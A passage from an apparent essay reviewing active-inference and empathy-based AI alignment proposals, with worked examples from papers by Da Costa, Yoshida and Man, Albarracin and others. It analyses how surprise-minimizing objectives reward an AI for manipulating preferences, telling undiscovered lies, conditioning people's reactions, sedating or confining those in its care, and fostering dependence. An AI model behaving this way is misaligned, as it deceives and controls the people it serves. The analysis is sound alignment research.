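Da Costa and colleagues expect the ambiguity term to make an AI curious about people. It would ask about someone's plans and feelings to find out how they are doing, and it would ask questions about an unclear request before acting. The researchers also note that an AI could use what it learns for competitive purposes.

The formula rewards clear signs however they come about. Suppose the kitchen AI looks at the woman's face to judge whether she is content, and her face shows the right sign 80% of the time. The ambiguity is 0.50 nats. If the AI asks her and she answers correctly 95% of the time, the ambiguity falls to 0.20. If it trains her to touch a green or red button after every meal, and she touches the right one 99% of the time, the ambiguity falls to 0.06, so the formula favors standardizing her reactions over asking her.

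A more serious fault appears if she learns to answer "fine" whatever she feels. Her answer is then perfectly predictable at every level of harm, so the ambiguity is zero, but the AI learns nothing from it. Ambiguity does not measure how much the AI can learn about the harm from an observation. An AI with a long planning horizon might still avoid this outcome because it will need information later to keep the risk low, but an AI with a short horizon lacks that reason. In practice, asking people therefore protects them only if they can still complain honestly and their complaints carry no penalty for the AI.

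*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about a different design. It considers an agent that makes petrol cars and loses reward when its output is hard to forecast. This penalty encourages the agent to gather information and avoid gambling, but also to pressure the people around it to become more predictable. The paper treats some of this pressure as ordinary, since road signs and markings also make drivers more predictable, but warns that an agent could apply so much that it conflicts with freedom or dignity. As a remedy, it proposes an input terminal that lets people change the penalty, with the agent designed to have no incentive to interfere with how they use it. The First Law has no equivalent, so the AI would also gain from making people's objections more predictable.

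### The cautions in the proposal itself

Da Costa and colleagues raise several of these difficulties themselves. A rock at rest behaves exactly as people expect, so under their definition it is aligned with everyone, even though it helps no one. They offer the First Law partly for this reason, since it requires the AI to act on harm to a person as well as conform to the person's expectations.

They also warn that empathy does not guarantee benevolence, since an adversary could use an accurate model of its opponent to deceive or manipulate it. They suggest that the key might be to require the AI to comply with the other's preferences. Even then they expect some deception, because a benevolent agent may find that a white lie improves someone's well-being. If well-being is defined as low surprise, this is not a rare exception, because any lie that agrees with what the person already believes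 and is never discovered causes almost no surprise.

Da Costa and colleagues' main safeguard is to limit what such an AI can do until it understands what is good for people better than they do. This guards against mistakes about the person's model, but it does not help in the breakfast example, where the AI knows the woman's model perfectly and calculates correctly. Better understanding would make the AI better at persuading people as well as serving them, so the safeguard depends on giving it a target that does not reward unwanted persuasion. The researchers present the laws as an aid to thinking, do not recommend implementing them as they stand, and say that anything beyond toy examples is a long way off.

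### Scoring by the person's earlier model

One possible repair, which comes from work on recommender systems, is to score every outcome by the person's model as it stood before the AI began to influence it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks "changes you in a way that makes you more predictable". *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) proposes to reward the algorithm for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, rather than for the user's actual clicks, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward.

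The repair works in both kitchen examples. Under the woman's original model, coffee has a surprise of 2.30 nats however she feels about it now, so the AI goes out for tea. Under the man's original model, every dish always has a surprise of 1.39 nats, so narrowing his tastes adds 5 nats and removes none.

This approach requires a model of people as they were before the AI influenced them. The 2020 paper specifies that the prediction must exclude the effects of influence, and suggests learning it from users who have each seen only one post. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines the more common practice of learning from past clicks. If the algorithm's influence changes how people react, the new reactions enter the data and shift the predictions, and the incentive to influence people returns. An AI under the First Law would face this difficulty from the start, because it has to interact with people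 to learn their models, and it may change those models before it has learned them well.

The main drawback of the repair is that it counts honest teaching as harm, because the frozen score penalizes the AI again each time a person encounters a truth she has already accepted. Suppose a woman believes with probability 0.95 that tests of her well will show clean water, and the AI finds lead in it. Telling her produces 3.00 nats of surprise. If she then expects lead with probability 0.95, each later test that finds it adds only 0.05 nats under her new model, and ten monthly results, including the first, total 3.46 nats. Under her original model, which the frozen score uses, each later result adds another 3.00 nats, for a total of 30. Ten false reports of clean water would total 0.51 nats.

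Designers could fix the way she learns and let her beliefs change. Her original model includes rules for responding to evidence, and by those rules the second bad result is much less surprising than the first. This brings the total back to about 3.46 nats, but the lie still produces less surprise. The AI would tell the truth only if it foresaw that her false belief would lead to something she would find even more improbable. If she gave a probability of 0.01 to falling ill from the water, illness would produce 4.61 nats of surprise, and the AI would have a reason to warn her. It would have no reason to correct a false belief that never led to such an event.

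Carroll and colleagues test the same repair on rewards and find other failures. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI takes its copy, the AI's best plan is to keep him one and to turn him back if he changes his mind. A therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns. Taking fresh copies may not help, because a person the AI has kept in one state may again express a preference for staying there. The repair can even lead the AI to change someone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that follows his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, although he rates every further moment at −10.

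Another option is to score the AI by the model that the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) develops a method like this for "delicate states", such as political beliefs, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. The agent calculates each action's reward as if the person's beliefs had followed their default course. If the woman would have heard about the lead from a neighbour within a year, then after a year the truth no longer lowers the AI's score. But the AI has to know what would have happened without it, and Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments cannot generally establish this beyond a single step, so the answer rests on the AI's causal model. The method also removes only the motive to change people. The AI may still change them as a side effect, so the approach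 is safe only if accidental influence is unlikely to do much damage.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these two, and conclude that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most protective objective accepts a plan only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about rates the plan at least as highly as having no AI. In Bob's case, the only plan that meets this condition is for the AI to do nothing.

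Not all of their results apply to the well, however. The rewards in their models represent what a person wants, and a woman who is confident that her water is clean would normally want to know if it weren't, so her earlier self would approve of the bad news. Teaching counts as harm under the repaired First Law because the law scores her forecasts. Separating her forecasts from her preferences would remove much of the problem, but it would mean giving up the claim that an AI can learn how to be aligned by learning a single model that merges expectations and preferences. It would also leave her preferences open to persuasion. Some, such as the need for water, resist it, but most tastes and opinions do not.

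### Free-energy equilibria

Da Costa and colleagues also suggest a form of alignment in which no agent has to model another's mind. The bacteria in the human gut, for example, are broadly aligned with their host and presumably have no theory of mind. They argue that the more basic question is which interactions lead to high well-being for every member of a group. They look for an answer in free-energy equilibria, which Hyland, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Free-Energy Equilibria* for agents with limited reasoning and possibly mistaken models. In such an equilibrium, each agent minimizes its own free energy given what the others do. The idea extends the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

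An equilibrium is stable, but it can still be bad for someone in it. Suppose the kitchen AI brews one drink before breakfast, and its makers have given it a preference for coffee, which is cheaper. The woman orders one drink. She gives probability 0.75 to ordering and getting tea, 0.15 to ordering and getting coffee, and 0.05 to each kind of mismatch. The AI gives 0.30 to tea, 0.60 to coffee, and 0.05 to each mismatch. In a simplified version where neither acts at random, the scores are as follows.

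| Outcome | Woman's surprise (nats) | AI's surprise (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| She orders tea and the AI brews tea | 0.29 | 1.20 |
| She orders coffee and the AI brews coffee | 1.90 | 0.51 |
| Order and drink differ | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Both matching outcomes are equilibria, because either party would end up at 3.00 nats by switching alone. Since the AI brews first, it can choose coffee and leave her to match it. Matching is then her best option, but she is still much worse off than she would be with tea. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (2025) makes this point about societies, which may settle into equilibria where a few agents control others to their detriment. It calls for research into what makes one equilibrium better for society than another.

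Later theory does not remove the difficulty. *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for agents with limited rationality and local information, the points where collective free energy stops changing correspond to approximate Nash equilibria. This connects free-energy minimization to game theory, but the woman's coffee is also a Nash equilibrium. *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions* (Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré, 2024) studied active-inference agents in games with several equilibria and found that the group does not necessarily minimize its total expected free energy.

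Hyland and colleagues propose to study cooperation by comparing equilibria with joint minimization, in which the agents lower their combined free energy. In the breakfast example, this favours tea, with a total of 1.49 nats against 2.41 for coffee. If preferences can change, the total can fall further, to 1.02 nats if the woman adopts the AI's preferences and both settle on coffee, or to 0.58 if the AI adopts hers and both settle on tea. Joint minimization therefore favours the AI adapting to her if its preferences can change. If its makers have fixed them, the total is lowest when she comes to want coffee.

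Da Costa and colleagues cite simulations in which populations converge, perhaps only over evolutionary time, on equilibria where all agents share one model and one set of preferences. Each agent's goal is then also the group's goal. If a person and an AI begin with different preferences, at least one of them must change to reach such an equilibrium, and the equilibrium itself does not determine which.

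## Agents that act to relieve another agent's state

When a person and an AI are poorly matched, engineers can design the AI to adapt to the person. Several small experiments have tested such agents. In this section, an empathic agent is one that models another agent's state and weighs that state in its own choices.

An earlier model, described in *Prediction Error Minimization for Emergence of Altruistic Behavior* (Baraglia, Nagai and Asada, 2014), had no such weight. Its simulated helper acted only to lower its own prediction error. The helper first learned common sequences of actions, such as taking a ball from a table and putting it in a box. If someone then stalled partway through a sequence, the helper's prediction error rose with the delay, and above a threshold the helper carried out the step it had predicted. After the most training, it acted in 55% of trials but helped in only 19%,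 because the step it predicted was usually not the one the other person needed. The error would also have vanished if the person had given up and started something else, because a new action resets the delay.

### A robot that makes room

*Active Inference With Empathy Mechanism for Socially Behaved Artificial Agents* (Matsumura, Esaki and colleagues, 2024) makes a mobile robot's choices depend directly on another agent's state. According to *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026), the robot reuses its own generative model to simulate the situation from the other agent's position. When it scores its possible moves, it includes an estimate of the other's inner state, and it can choose a move that lowers the other's expected free energy. The forecasts of movement come from a social-force model, in which destinations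 attract an agent and nearby bodies repel it.

Matsumura and colleagues compared this robot with one that ran standard active inference. In tests with two agents, the empathic robot travelled 8.2% farther than the standard one, while shortening the other agent's journey by 13.7% and widening the gap between them by 25.8%.

The robot also behaved more socially among altruistic agents and less socially among selfish ones. That may stop others from taking advantage of it, but it could also lead the robot to give less room to someone rushing to a hospital bed because they look selfish.

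The same group, at the Japanese company Hitachi, had earlier tested four robots that approached an intersection at the same time from different directions. *e-person Architecture and Framework for Human-AI Co-adventure Relationship* (Esaki, Matsumura and colleagues, 2025) explains that each robot planned its path by inferring how that path looked to the others. A robot that takes the path others expect lowers their uncertainty without changing them.

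Esaki and colleagues treat working with others to reduce uncertainty as the basis of ethics, and they discuss who should adapt to whom. Designers can alter buildings to suit robots, for example by removing steps, or build robots to suit people. Esaki and colleagues prefer to adapt the robots because machines generally adapt faster than people, though they expect both people and machines to adapt in the end. They have not yet applied their framework to purposes and values, where an AI would have the most room to change people instead of serving them.

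In *Modeling Human Prediction and Robot Compassion for Passing Behavior*, Okada and Yanagisawa (2022) measured surprise more directly, although their person was also simulated. A robot and a person met head-on in a passage, and the person preferred either to walk straight ahead or to keep to one side. The robot had no compassion, correct compassion (it added the person's preferred outcome to its own aims) or mistaken compassion (it added the wrong preference). Over 50 runs per condition, compassion made a smooth passing more likely and reduced the person's surprise. Even mistaken compassion sometimes reduced surprise compared with no compassion, so less surprise is weak evidence that a robot has understood what a person wants.

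### Agents that share hunger

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, started from the body instead of from expectations. Their model was an experiment with capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh when only one of them can reach it. Each simulated agent has an energy level and a drive D, which measures how far that level is from a healthy one. The agent earns reward when its drive falls:

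r = β(D_t − D_{t+1})

where β is a constant. Yoshida and Man trained the agents in three environments with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind the particle-tagging agent.

| Environment | The partner's situation | How energy changes | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food sharing | Cannot act; the helper either eats or passes food | Drops from high to low with probability 0.1 per step | 25,000 |
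| Corridor of five cells | Trapped at the opposite end from the food | Falls by 0.003 per step; a meal adds 0.1 | 1 million |
| Open field | Moves and feeds itself unless stranded | Falls by 0.001 per step | 20 million |

In the corridor, the drive is the square of the energy level, with zero as the healthy value, so overfeeding raises it as much as hunger does. In the field, either agent can help the other. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move, and a random accident can bring either agent to that point. It then has about 300 steps before its energy reaches −1 and the episode ends, unless its partner brings food.

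Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the helper. The first had only its own drive. The second could also observe its partner's energy. The third could not observe it, but its drive included half of its partner's:

D = D_helper + 0.5 D_partner

The fourth had both the observation and the coupling.

Only the two coupled versions learned to help, and they did so in all three environments. In the food-sharing test, the coupled version that could not see its partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution. The one that could see it passed food mainly when its partner's energy was low.

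The scores in the food-sharing test show why observation was not enough. The drive is −ln P*, where P* is 0.95 for high energy and 0.05 for low, so an agent scores 0.05 nats when full and 3.00 when hungry. If a full helper passes food to a hungry partner, it has a one-in-ten risk of losing energy, which raises its own expected drive at the next step by 0.29 nats. An uncoupled helper gets nothing in return, even if it sees the hunger clearly, while a coupled helper gains 1.47 nats.

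The result of this first test therefore follows almost directly from the reward, and Yoshida and Man's analysis of the possible moves predicts it. The field is more informative because either agent might later need rescuing, which could have given even an uncoupled agent a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. The uncoupled agents still did not learn to help.

### Learning to read a partner's hunger

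The 2024 helpers received their partner's true energy level from the simulator. Yoshida and Man (2025) removed this access in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*. Each agent now showed an outward expression, five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The helper learned a decoder that inferred its own energy from its own expressions, then applied it to its partner's expressions.

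In the corridor, coupled helpers with a trained decoder kept both agents alive for about 2,100 to 2,800 steps on average. Helpers that could read their partner's state but had no coupling kept both alive for only about 350. A partner that starts at the healthy level and never eats lasts 333 steps, so reading alone added almost nothing to survival.

Coupled helpers with an untrained decoder still managed about 1,100 to 1,600 steps, with wide variation between runs. Yoshida and Man did not expect this and say it needs further study. Like the robot with mistaken compassion, these helpers did some good despite poorly representing the other's state. But they had few ways to do harm, since the only thing a helper could do to its partner was feed it.

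The decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions in the same way. Matsumura and colleagues' robot relies on a similar resemblance when it reuses its own model. An AI has no hunger or face of its own, so it would have to learn what a hungry person looks like from people's behaviour and reports, which are easier to influence than their energy reserves.

### Could the helper change the partner instead?

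The empathic robot lowers its own estimate of the other agent's expected free energy. Because that quantity depends on what the other agent prefers, the robot could in principle lower it by changing the preference. If a traveller wants to reach the far exit of a crowded station, a robot could clear a path for her or convince her that the near exit will do, and either would lower its estimate. Persuasion would even score well on the two-agent test, because she would walk a shorter distance. The tests involved only movement, so they do not show which option a robot would choose if it could persuade people.

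A coupled agent reduces a drive that includes its partner's drive. In the food-sharing test, the partner's drive is its surprise at its own energy level, measured against a preference that the designers fixed, so the partner cannot get used to hunger the way people in the model of stress habituation get used to bad treatment.

This suggests a reply to the worry about shaping expectations: persuasion cannot remove hunger or bodily danger. Suppose a man expects lunch, and his AI can lower his expectations more easily than it can bring the food. Persuasion can remove most of his surprise at a missed lunch, as with the coffee at breakfast, but his hunger, as scored by the food-sharing drive, stays at 3.00 nats until he eats, whatever he believes.

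Yoshida and Man also say that the variables a body regulates are not arbitrary, because the agent's ability to survive and function depends on them. Designers can therefore set a target for blood sugar or body temperature from medical knowledge, without first learning it from a person whom the AI may already have influenced. A doctor can also check the result without relying on the AI's report or the person's opinion. So empathy tied to bodily needs leaves less room for manipulation than empathy tied to expectations, provided the AI's score depends on the body itself and not on signs of distress.

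### Sedation and confinement

The 2025 agents do not meet that condition, because their score depends on their partner's facial expression. If the corridor contained a sedative, the helper could gain more by sedating its partner than by feeding it. A partner with an energy of −0.8 contributes 0.32 to the helper's drive, after weighting by one half. A meal raises the partner's energy to −0.7 and lowers that contribution by 0.075. A sedative that made its face look like that of an agent at −0.1 would lower the contribution by 0.315, more than four times as much. The sedated partner would starve within 67 steps, but the helper would keep its reward because there is no separate penalty for the partner's death.

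Coupling the helper to its partner's true energy, as in the 2024 design, would remove this reward for hiding hunger, but the helper would still have a reason to sedate its partner. If a sedative halved the partner's rate of energy use, one meal would last 67 steps instead of 33, and the helper could make half as many trips.

Bodily danger creates a stronger incentive to confine people. While both agents in the field can move, each has an accident about once every 2,000 steps. If a helper could hold its partner still and keep it fed, the partner would have fewer accidents, and the helper would lower its own score further than if it let the partner roam. The equivalent in a care home is an AI that keeps residents in their chairs to prevent falls, which would make them measurably safer but would still be a form of control.

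### Dependence

The form of the reward prevents one kind of abuse, in which a helper lets its partner go hungry to earn credit for feeding it later. The helper loses reward as the partner's drive rises and only regains it as the drive falls. Because training counts later rewards slightly less, the cycle ends in a small loss.

However, the helper gets no reward for its partner's independence itself. In the first two environments, the partner cannot feed itself. If the helper in the corridor could also open its partner's cage, it would have a reason to do so only if the partner then fed itself well enough, or if the saved trips made up for any shortfall. An AI that cooks for an elderly man faces a similar choice. If it produces meals more reliably than he does, taking over the kitchen lowers his expected hunger. After a year he may have lost the habit of cooking, which would strengthen the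 case for leaving the AI in charge. He has less influence over his own life and would be worse off if the AI broke down, even though it has not deceived him or left him hungry.

The open field is better in this respect because each agent may need the other. Yoshida and Man's agents also shared one network there, so neither had an advantage in skill. An AI and the person it cares for would rarely be so close in skill.

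### Needs that are not bodily

Doctors have a target range for blood sugar, but none for how much friendship, privacy or interesting work a person needs. An AI coupled to such needs would have to learn the target from the person, which brings back the problem with defining well-being as low surprise under the person's own model. Suppose an AI is coupled to a widow's reported loneliness. It might lower that loneliness by arranging visits from her friends, or by becoming her main company and gradually teaching her to want fewer visits.

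Leaving those needs out of the score causes a different problem, because an AI coupled only to the body would override them. The corridor's drive gives an energy of −0.5 the same score whether the agent lacks food or has chosen not to eat. An AI built this way would therefore treat a person fasting for Ramadan or on hunger strike as in need, and would have a reason to press food on them. If designers told the AI to discount hunger that a person has chosen, it could lower its score by getting a hungry person to agree to miss a meal.

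## Empathic agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the food-sharing and corridor tests, a helper's partner could receive food but could not take advantage of the helper. Albarracin and colleagues put empathic agents into a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partner can exploit them. Like Matsumura and colleagues' robot, these agents weigh another agent's expected free energy when choosing actions. The August 2026 revision of the paper distinguishes predicting what someone will do from caring how things turn out for them, two abilities that people often lump together as empathy.

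### The game and the blended score

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 points each | Agent 0, partner 5 |
| Agent defects | Agent 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

In each round, an agent earns more by defecting, whatever its partner does. But two defectors earn 1 point each, while two cooperators earn 3. In most of the experiments, a pair played 100 rounds and could learn from earlier ones.

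Each agent scores a move a by

G_social(a) = (1 − λ) G_self(a) + λ G_other(a)

where G_self is the agent's own expected free energy and G_other is its estimate of its partner's. The weight λ runs from 0, for an agent that counts only its own outcome, to 1, for an agent that counts only its partner's. The designers choose λ, and it stays the same for the whole game. The agents see the result of every round exactly, so ambiguity is zero and each G is simply the expected number of points with the sign reversed.

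Suppose an agent with λ = 0.4 thinks its partner will cooperate with probability 0.8.

| Agent's move | Agent's expected points | Partner's expected points | Blended points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2.4 | 3.4 | 0.6 × 2.4 + 0.4 × 3.4 = 2.80 |
| Defect | 4.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 2.60 |

Cooperation wins by 0.20 points. In general, if q is the probability that the partner cooperates, the advantage of cooperating is 5λ − q − 1. The agent does not always take the better move. It cooperates with probability

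1 / (1 + exp(−β(5λ − q − 1)))

where β is the precision of its choices, or how consistently it follows its own scores. With β = 4, the value in most of the simulations, this agent cooperates 69% of the time. With λ = 0.3 it would cooperate 23% of the time, and with λ = 0.6, 99%.

The formula can produce the reverse of reciprocity. If the partner is sure to defect, the agent loses 1 point by cooperating and the partner gains 4, so cooperating is worthwhile for any λ above 0.2. If the partner is sure to cooperate, the agent loses 2 points by cooperating and the partner gains only 3, so λ has to exceed 0.4. An agent with λ = 0.3 that looks one round ahead will therefore usually cooperate with a partner it expects to defect and defect against one it expects to cooperate.

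### Learning what the partner is like

To forecast its partner's next move, the agent uses a particle filter, a method that keeps many guesses at once and reweights them as evidence arrives. Each guess, or particle, gives the partner four traits: a general leaning toward cooperation (α), a tendency to repay the agent's last known move (ρ), a precision (β) and a concern for others (λ_j). The particle then predicts that the partner will cooperate with probability

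1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + ρf + 5λ_j − p − 1)))

where f is +1 if the agent's last known move was to cooperate and −1 if it was to defect, and p is how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate.

For example, an agent might have two equally weighted particles, with α and ρ at zero, β at 1 and p at 0.5. One sets the partner's λ_j to 0.6 and predicts cooperation with probability 0.82. The other sets it to 0.1 and predicts cooperation with probability 0.27. The combined forecast is 0.54. If the partner cooperates, the weights shift to about 0.75 and 0.25 and the forecast rises to 0.68. A second cooperative move would then surprise the agent by 0.38 nats, compared with 0.61 for the first. While the particles still disagree, the agent relies more on a simpler forecast calculated from the partner's payoffs.

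An agent that uses the filter also adds an information-gain term to each move's score. The term is larger when the agent expects the partner's next action to reveal more about λ_j. In the example, seeing one action would reduce the agent's uncertainty about λ_j by 0.16 nats on average. The score counts points and nats on the same scale, so the term could change a close choice like the one in the table, but only if one move would reveal more than the other. Albarracin and colleagues have not yet measured how much this term changes behaviour on its own.

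The agent never has to infer what its partner wants, because the game supplies the payoffs. An AI dealing with a person would also have to infer what that person wants.

### Prediction without concern

When both agents had the same λ, cooperation rose steeply over a narrow range of λ values. The table gives the share of rounds in which both cooperated, averaged over 20 runs.

| λ of both agents | With the particle filter | Without it |
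|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.195 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 | 0.530 | 0.285 |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| 0.7 | 0.991 | 0.997 |

With the filter, mutual cooperation passes 0.5 near λ = 0.40 and 0.8 by λ = 0.50. This roughly matches the hand calculation, in which two agents that expect each other to cooperate both need a λ above 0.4 to do so.

Albarracin and colleagues then compared three kinds of agent over 25 runs per pairing. The first had λ = 0 and no filter, the second added the filter, and the third had the filter and λ = 0.6. Pairs of the first kind defected together in every round. Pairs of the second kind, which could predict but had no empathy, had a mutual cooperation rate of 0.00 and defected together in 96% of rounds. Pairs of the third kind cooperated in 95% of rounds.

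For agents that look only one round ahead, the formula guarantees this result, because with λ at zero the advantage of cooperating is −q − 1, which is negative whatever the agent predicts. The comparison is therefore better understood as a clear demonstration than as a discovery. Albarracin and colleagues say that any design that keeps its forecast of the partner separate from the weight it gives the partner's outcome should behave this way, whether or not it uses free energy. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled helpers, which could see a partner's hunger but did not relieve it, fit this pattern.

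Better prediction had a small effect. When the partner's λ was 0.7 and the agent's was 0.4, the filter raised mutual cooperation from 46.9% to 52.8%. Albarracin and colleagues suggest that recognizing a cooperative partner helps near the threshold, but their formula implies the opposite, because certainty that a partner will cooperate makes defecting more tempting. A learned forecast slightly short of certainty would produce the same small rise.

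Two other sets of runs support this reading. In both, an agent with λ = 0.2 and no filter met a partner with λ = 0.7. The pair cooperated in 49% of rounds in one set and 2% in the other. The formula gives 50% for an agent sure that its partner will defect and 2% for an agent sure that its partner will cooperate, so the two sets probably differed in what the agent expected. If so, this mildly caring agent cooperated far more often when it wrongly expected its partner to defect.

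### Forecasting an exploiter and cooperating anyway

When one agent cared more than the other, it was exploited. An agent with λ = 0.6 kept cooperating while its selfish partner defected, and it earned 4.99 points a round less than its partner, close to the largest possible gap of 5.

In a separate test, an agent with λ = 0.6 played 100 rounds against a program that always defected. The agent predicted the defections almost perfectly, with a Brier score of 0.001. This score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so zero is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The agent's surprise at each defection was therefore only about 0.03 nats, but it kept cooperating and earned nothing while the program earned 5 points a round. Foreseeing defection strengthened its case for cooperating. For this agent, cooperating has an advantage over defecting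 of 2 points when the opponent is certain to defect and 1 point when the opponent is certain to cooperate.

The exploited agent's blended score is 3 points, the same as under mutual cooperation, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5 = 3. Whether its generosity is a fault depends on whose points it gives away. An AI that gives a person 5 points and keeps none may be serving that person well. But if its points represent its owner's money or another user's time, that owner or user bears the loss.

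No fixed λ solves this for an agent that looks one round ahead. The agent needs a λ above 0.4 to cooperate reliably with a cooperator, but with any λ that high it will also cooperate with a defector.

### Pairs that synchronize on the worse outcome

Albarracin and colleagues also measured how often the two agents made the same move. Pairs with λ = 0.7 were almost always making the same move within about ten rounds. Pairs with λ = 0.1 also came to match, but by both defecting. Pairs with very unequal concern kept making opposite moves. Matching visible moves is much weaker than generalized synchrony, which concerns the agents' internal dynamics.

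| Concern in the pair | Usual pattern | Points per round | Do the moves match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | Yes |
| Both low | Both defect | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| One high, one low | One exploits the other | 0 and 5 | No |

All three patterns are steady enough for a good forecaster to predict them with almost no surprise. We therefore can't tell from low surprise which pattern a pair is in, and matching moves occur in both the best outcome for the pair and the worst. A designer who tested an AI by how well it and its user predicted each other would also need to check what each of them was getting.

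After an accidental defection, high-concern pairs quickly returned to cooperation, which Albarracin and colleagues compare to apology and forgiveness. The mechanism is simpler, because an agent with high λ has no tendency to retaliate, so one bad move does not set off others. The agent would respond the same way to a deliberate defection.

### Looking further ahead

The agents described so far considered only the current round. Albarracin and colleagues also built agents that score every sequence of moves over the next two or three rounds, predicting the partner's responses. When one of these agents played a partner with the same λ, planning three rounds ahead instead of one lowered mutual cooperation from 0.195 to 0.141 at λ = 0.3 and from 0.529 to 0.461 at λ = 0.4. These partners barely responded to the agent's previous move, so cooperating in one round gained the agent little in later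 rounds.

The result was the opposite against tit-for-tat, a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. An agent with λ = 0.3 cooperated in 47.0% of rounds when looking one round ahead and 94.7% when looking two ahead. The blended points for each plan when tit-for-tat is about to cooperate show why.

| Plan | This round | Next round | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
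| Cooperate, then cooperate | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Cooperate, then defect | 3.0 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Defect, then cooperate | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Defect, then defect | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

An agent that sees only the first column defects, but one that sees both columns cooperates because its current move determines its partner's next move. The best plan ends with a defection, but the agent makes a new plan each round and so keeps postponing the defection.

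The agent cooperates here because it can steer its partner. Its λ was the same in both cases, and with λ = 0 the calculation still favours cooperating first, by 8 points to 6. Albarracin and colleagues accept that patient self-interest may explain some of what they attribute to concern.

In this case the steering benefited both sides. The agent's average rose from about 2.4 points a round to 2.9, and tit-for-tat's average must have been nearly the same, because a player can never finish more than 5 points ahead of it. But this protection depends on the partner's ability to retaliate. An agent with λ = 0.1 that plans two rounds ahead cooperates with tit-for-tat and refuses to cooperate with a constant defector, but it also keeps defecting against anyone who always cooperates, because that person never gives it a reason to stop. People who are very trusting, or too dependent on an AI to walk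 away from it, are in this position.

Programs can also steer people. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) paired students with computer programs in a game with the same payoffs. An "extortionate" program never cooperated after the student defected. After the student cooperated, it cooperated with probability 0.69 or 0.54, depending on its own last move. With these probabilities, the program's payoff exceeds 1 point, the payoff for mutual defection, by about three times as much as the student's does, however the student plays.

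In 500 rounds against the extortionate program, 32 students who knew they faced a computer raised their cooperation from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. The program averaged 2.94 points a round, which by the three-to-one rule left the students with about 1.65. That was more than they would have earned if both sides had always defected, but little more than half of what they would have earned from full cooperation. A generous program, which students exploited more than it exploited them, averaged only 2.26. The extortionate program came close to controlling the students, because they could reduce its earnings only by reducing their own.

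Students who did not know they faced a computer showed no such rise in cooperation, and neither did those who played only 60 rounds. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, 2014) reports an earlier experiment that also lasted 60 rounds and did not tell players what kind of opponent they faced. Extortionate programs still earned more than the people they played, but generous programs earned more than extortionate ones.

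### What a fixed payoff leaves out

In the game studied by Albarracin and colleagues, G_other is the partner's payoff, which the rules fix. The agent can influence what its partner does but not what its partner wants, so it cannot improve its score by shaping preferences, as the kitchen AI could by persuading a woman to expect coffee. The high cooperation rates show that concern for the partner leads to cooperation when the partner's preferences are fixed, but the same agent might behave differently if it could change them.

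Suppose the agent could persuade its partner to value being exploited at 3 points, as much as mutual cooperation. With λ = 0.6, exploiting a cooperative partner would be worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.0 blended points before the persuasion and 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 after it, compared with 3.0 for mutual cooperation. The agent would do best to persuade its partner and then exploit it, and this holds for every λ below 1. More concern for the partner would not remove the incentive, because the concern is for the partner's satisfaction, which the persuasion raises even though the partner still collects no points.

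Like Da Costa and colleagues, Albarracin and colleagues warn that an agent with low empathy could use an accurate model of someone to manipulate them. They compare this to "dark" empathy in people, which combines good perspective-taking with little concern for the other person. They say their results show the risk directly, since low-empathy agents with the filter exploited empathic partners.

The results support only part of this warning. Selfish agents without the filter exploited the same partners by the same 4.99 points, so in this game the exploiters gained nothing from understanding their victims, because defecting every time was enough. Manipulation would require an agent that can deceive or persuade, and these agents can only cooperate or defect.

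An agent's moves in the game also don't show whether it is malicious or merely indifferent to its partner. When Albarracin and colleagues gave agents a negative weight on their partner's outcome, so that they favored their partner losing, pairs defected together in 100.0% of rounds, compared with 99.9% for selfish pairs.

### Concern that depends on the partner

Albarracin and colleagues propose making λ depend on the partner as a remedy for exploitation. The agent already estimates its partner's concern, λ_j, but uses the estimate only to forecast. Under the proposal, which they have not yet built for this model, the agent would lower its own λ when its partner seemed not to care and raise it when its partner seemed to care.

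The idea is older than these agents. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, modelled people whose weight on another person's income depends on the weight they believe that person has. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, built a working version, the Bayesian Reciprocator. In a game for two it maximizes

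U = R_self + B × R_other

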